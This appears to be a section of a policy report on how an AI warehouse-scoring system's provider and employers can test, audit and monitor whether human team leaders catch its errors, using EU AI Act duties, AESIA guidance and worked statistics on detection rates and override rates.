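Nuclear control rooms are a closer precedent, because operators have to judge whether automatic systems and instruments are right. NUREG-0711, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for reviewing control room design, includes a test called *integrated system validation*, in which crews work through normal operations, emergencies, and failures of instruments and automation in a realistic simulator. Evaluators record what happens to the simulated plant, along with the crew's task performance, situation awareness and workload. They decide beforehand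 which measures determine whether the design passes and which only help to explain problems.

The guidance also warns against biased samples. Participants should not come from the design organisation, and evaluators should not choose crews because they are known to be good. The tests should cover the smallest crew allowed as well as the normal one. After the plant opens, its operator keeps monitoring human performance to check that it has not declined.

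The provider of the picking software could adopt most of these methods, but it would have less control than a nuclear regulator over how people supervise the system in use. The regulator licenses operators and can enforce staffing levels. The software may go to hundreds of warehouses, where team leaders need no licence and managers decide how much time they get to supervise it. A simulator test is also a tiny part of the cost of a reactor, but a test would be a larger share of the cost of a small software product.

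### A test for the picking software

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends a "forced error" mode in its guide to human oversight. The provider builds in this mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the employer uses it to test and train supervisors before the system goes live. AESIA wants the mode to work only in test environments, because deliberate errors in a live system could cause real mistakes.

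The provider of the picking software could recruit 60 team leaders from warehouses of different sizes, including new staff and people who work nights. None of them would work for the provider. Each would review 40 withheld scores in a copy of the software while dealing with phone calls and other normal interruptions. The results would not affect any picker's shifts.

Four of each team leader's 40 scores would be wrong, the same rate as in the provider's earlier test, where 12 of 120 withheld scores were wrong. Matching that rate matters because people miss more errors when errors are rare. The wrong scores would come from real cases where the cause of the error is known, such as a faulty scanner. Team leaders would receive different cases, and would know that errors were possible but not how many there were.

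Chance would decide who gets 15 minutes per score and who gets two. To see what would happen without supervision, the provider would simply leave the same scores unchanged. The results might look like this:

| | No review | 15 minutes per score | 2 minutes per score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores at the start | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong scores corrected | 0 | 72 | 30 |
| Right scores wrongly changed, out of 1,080 | 0 | 22 | 43 |
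| Wrong scores at the end | 120 | 70 | 133 |
| Wrong scores per 1,000 weekly scores | 12 | 7 | 13.3 |

A 15-minute review brings the software below its limit of 8, but a two-minute review leaves more wrong scores than no review at all. The provider could then sell the software only to employers who agree to allow enough time, and would have evidence to justify that condition.

The assessment has to count right scores that team leaders change as well as wrong scores that remain, because a team leader who changed every score would catch every error but also change every right score. In its technical documentation, the provider reported 5 remaining wrong scores in 1,000 but left out the 2 right scores that team leaders had changed. Including them gives 7, much closer to the limit. The provider might give wrongly changed scores less weight, since a score wrongly raised above 70 does not take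 any shifts away from that picker, but it should decide this before seeing the results.

The test should also record whether a team leader doubted a score, separately from whether they corrected it. Walter's experiment suggests that doubting a score and correcting it are different skills. If team leaders notice a problem but enter the wrong correction, they may need access to the maintenance log more than another warning about automation bias. A working group at the seminar reported by Langer and colleagues also proposed measuring supervisors' knowledge, motivation and mental load, and the time they take to resolve a problem.

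The standard of success depends on what the provider claims. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding levels: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and *synergy*, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. The test above covers error detection. To claim synergy, the provider would also need to test another group of team leaders who assess pickers without the software.

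The participants would spend 340 hours on reviews. At €30 an hour, their time would cost €10,200, which is more than the Commission's estimate for verifying an average high-risk system. This excludes the cost of designing and analysing the test. Divided among 100 customers, the €10,200 would be about €100 per customer. A provider with three customers would have a much stronger case for a smaller or shared test.

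### Twenty-nine detections in a row

Suppose a provider wants to claim with 95% confidence that team leaders catch at least 90% of wrong scores. If team leaders caught exactly 90%, their chance of catching all of *n* independent errors would be 0.9ⁿ, and at any lower rate it would be smaller. The claim requires this chance to be at most 5%. It is 5.2% for 28 errors and 4.7% for 29, so the provider needs 29 detections in a row.

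The number rises quickly for stronger claims:

| Claimed detection rate | Detections in a row needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| At least 80% | 14 |
| At least 90% | 29 |
| At least 95% | 59 |
| At least 99% | 299 |

A perfect run is a harsh requirement, because team leaders who catch 95% of errors have only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row. The provider can plan a larger test that tolerates some misses. To support the same 90% claim, it could allow one miss in 46 errors or two in 61. It must choose the number of errors in advance, because a provider that kept adding errors until the result looked good could eventually pass by luck.

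The calculation also assumes that the detections are independent, which they are not if they all come from one person. Repeated trials with one person reveal little about how well others will do the job. Suppose 70% of team leaders always recognise a scanner fault and 30% never do, so the average detection rate is 70%, well below the claim. If the provider tests one randomly chosen team leader on 29 faults, it still has a 70% chance of seeing a perfect result. If it tests 29 randomly chosen team leaders on one fault each, that chance falls to about 1 in 31,000.

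Real differences between people are less extreme, and statisticians correct for them with a simple formula:

effective number of trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (trials per person − 1) × correlation)

The correlation is 0 if individual differences don't affect the results, and 1 if each person either catches everything or misses everything. Suppose it is 0.3. In the provider's earlier test, 20 team leaders each reviewed 12 wrong scores. Those 240 trials give about as much information as 56 independent ones. In the new test, the 30 people with 15 minutes per score each face 4 wrong scores, and their 120 trials give about as much information as 63 independent ones. The new test provides slightly more information with half as many trials because more people take part.

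That group caught 60% of the errors. With 63 effective trials, the true rate could plausibly be between 48% and 72%. The errors also need to be of different kinds, since catching the same scanner fault 29 times would not show that team leaders notice a blocked aisle.

### Evidence after the sale

A test before sale covers one version of the software and a sample of team leaders. The AI Act creates a route for later evidence:

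| Who | Provision | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Article 26(5) | Monitor the system according to its instructions and, where relevant, inform the provider |
| Provider | Article 72 | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, and check that it still meets the requirements |
| Provider | Article 73 | Report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority |

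Team leaders produce much of this evidence in their normal work. AESIA recommends that a system record both what it proposed and what the supervisor finally did. A warehouse with 50 pickers has only about six withheld scores a week, too few to reveal a pattern, but a provider with 200 such customers could see 1,200 a week. If team leaders normally change 90 of these and that rises to 180 after an update, the provider has a good reason to look for a fault.

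However, the provider may not receive the data. Article 26 does not require employers to send their logs to the provider routinely, and "where relevant" leaves room for judgement. The purchase contract can require regular reports, with pickers' names removed. Bauer expects that until late 2027, contracts will be the only way, if there is one, to settle whether human supervision is real.

If an employer has reason to think that using the software as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties under Article 73.

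Serious incidents include malfunctions that lead to harm indirectly, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The law firm Jones Walker (2025) gives reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the severity and type of incident. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice accompanying draft guidance on the reporting duty, lists early detection of risks and quick action among its aims. Both 2025 sources give August 2026 as the start date, but they predate the Digital Omnibus. For employment software, the duty will probably have no practical effect before December 2027.

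Few failures of supervision are likely to reach an authority this way. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Scores that systematically fall when pickers are pregnant could qualify. A single faulty scanner that lowers a picker's score and costs them €224 probably would not, even if a team leader approved the score without reading it.

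The rules also give employers a reason not to investigate their team leaders' decisions, because an investigation may reveal a problem that obliges the employer to report it and suspend the software. Failing to monitor breaches Article 26(5), but an authority would find this hard to detect from outside.

### What a low override rate means

The easiest figure to take from the logs is the *override rate*, the share of reviewed outputs that supervisors change. It depends on three things at once:

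override rate = error rate × share of errors caught + (1 − error rate) × share of right outputs wrongly changed

A low rate can mean that the software makes few mistakes or that supervisors notice few of them. Suppose team leaders at two warehouses each change 50 of 1,000 withheld scores, an override rate of 5%:

| | Warehouse A | Warehouse B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores | 45 | 210 |
| Caught | 40 | 42 |
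| Missed | 5 | 168 |
| Right scores wrongly changed | 10 | 8 |
| Total changed | 50 | 50 |

The logs look the same, but pickers at warehouse B are far worse off. A manager who saw only the override rate might conclude that the software works equally well at both sites.

An audit with known errors can separate the two cases. The auditor mixes some scores known to be wrong with others known to be right, and finds that team leaders catch 90% of the wrong ones at warehouse A but only 20% at warehouse B. At both sites they wrongly change 1% of the right ones. The auditor can then estimate how often the software itself is wrong:

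error rate = (override rate − share wrongly changed) ÷ (share caught − share wrongly changed)

This gives (5% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or about 4.5%, for warehouse A and (5% − 1%) ÷ (20% − 1%), or about 21%, for warehouse B. The two sites need different remedies. Warehouse B has to find out both why its team leaders miss so many errors and why the software fails there so often, perhaps because of old scanners. If team leaders were equally likely to change a right score as a wrong one, the formula would not work, because their overrides would contain no information about the software.

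Such an audit is best done during normal work, when team leaders do not know which scores are planted. Airports do this with images of fake weapons. AESIA advises keeping forced errors out of live systems, which is a sensible default, but the software could plant errors safely if it kept every planted score out of the shift plan, even when a team leader confirmed it. Team leaders know their staff and would spot invented pickers, so the software would have to show an altered copy of a real picker's score and restore the original immediately after the review.

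The number of planted errors also matters. If six scores are withheld each week and one in ten has a planted error, a single site would need almost a year to reach 30 planted errors. Planting errors much more often would make team leaders unusually alert, so it is better to combine results from similar sites.

Audits can also change how team leaders behave. If managers use the results to discipline individuals, team leaders may start to doubt every score and change more of the correct ones. A German works council could make its agreement conditional on managers seeing results only for whole sites.

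If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the audit will make both the team leaders and the software look better than they are. Auditors should therefore include errors that team leaders have missed. Pickers who successfully disputed a confirmed score are among the few people who can supply examples.
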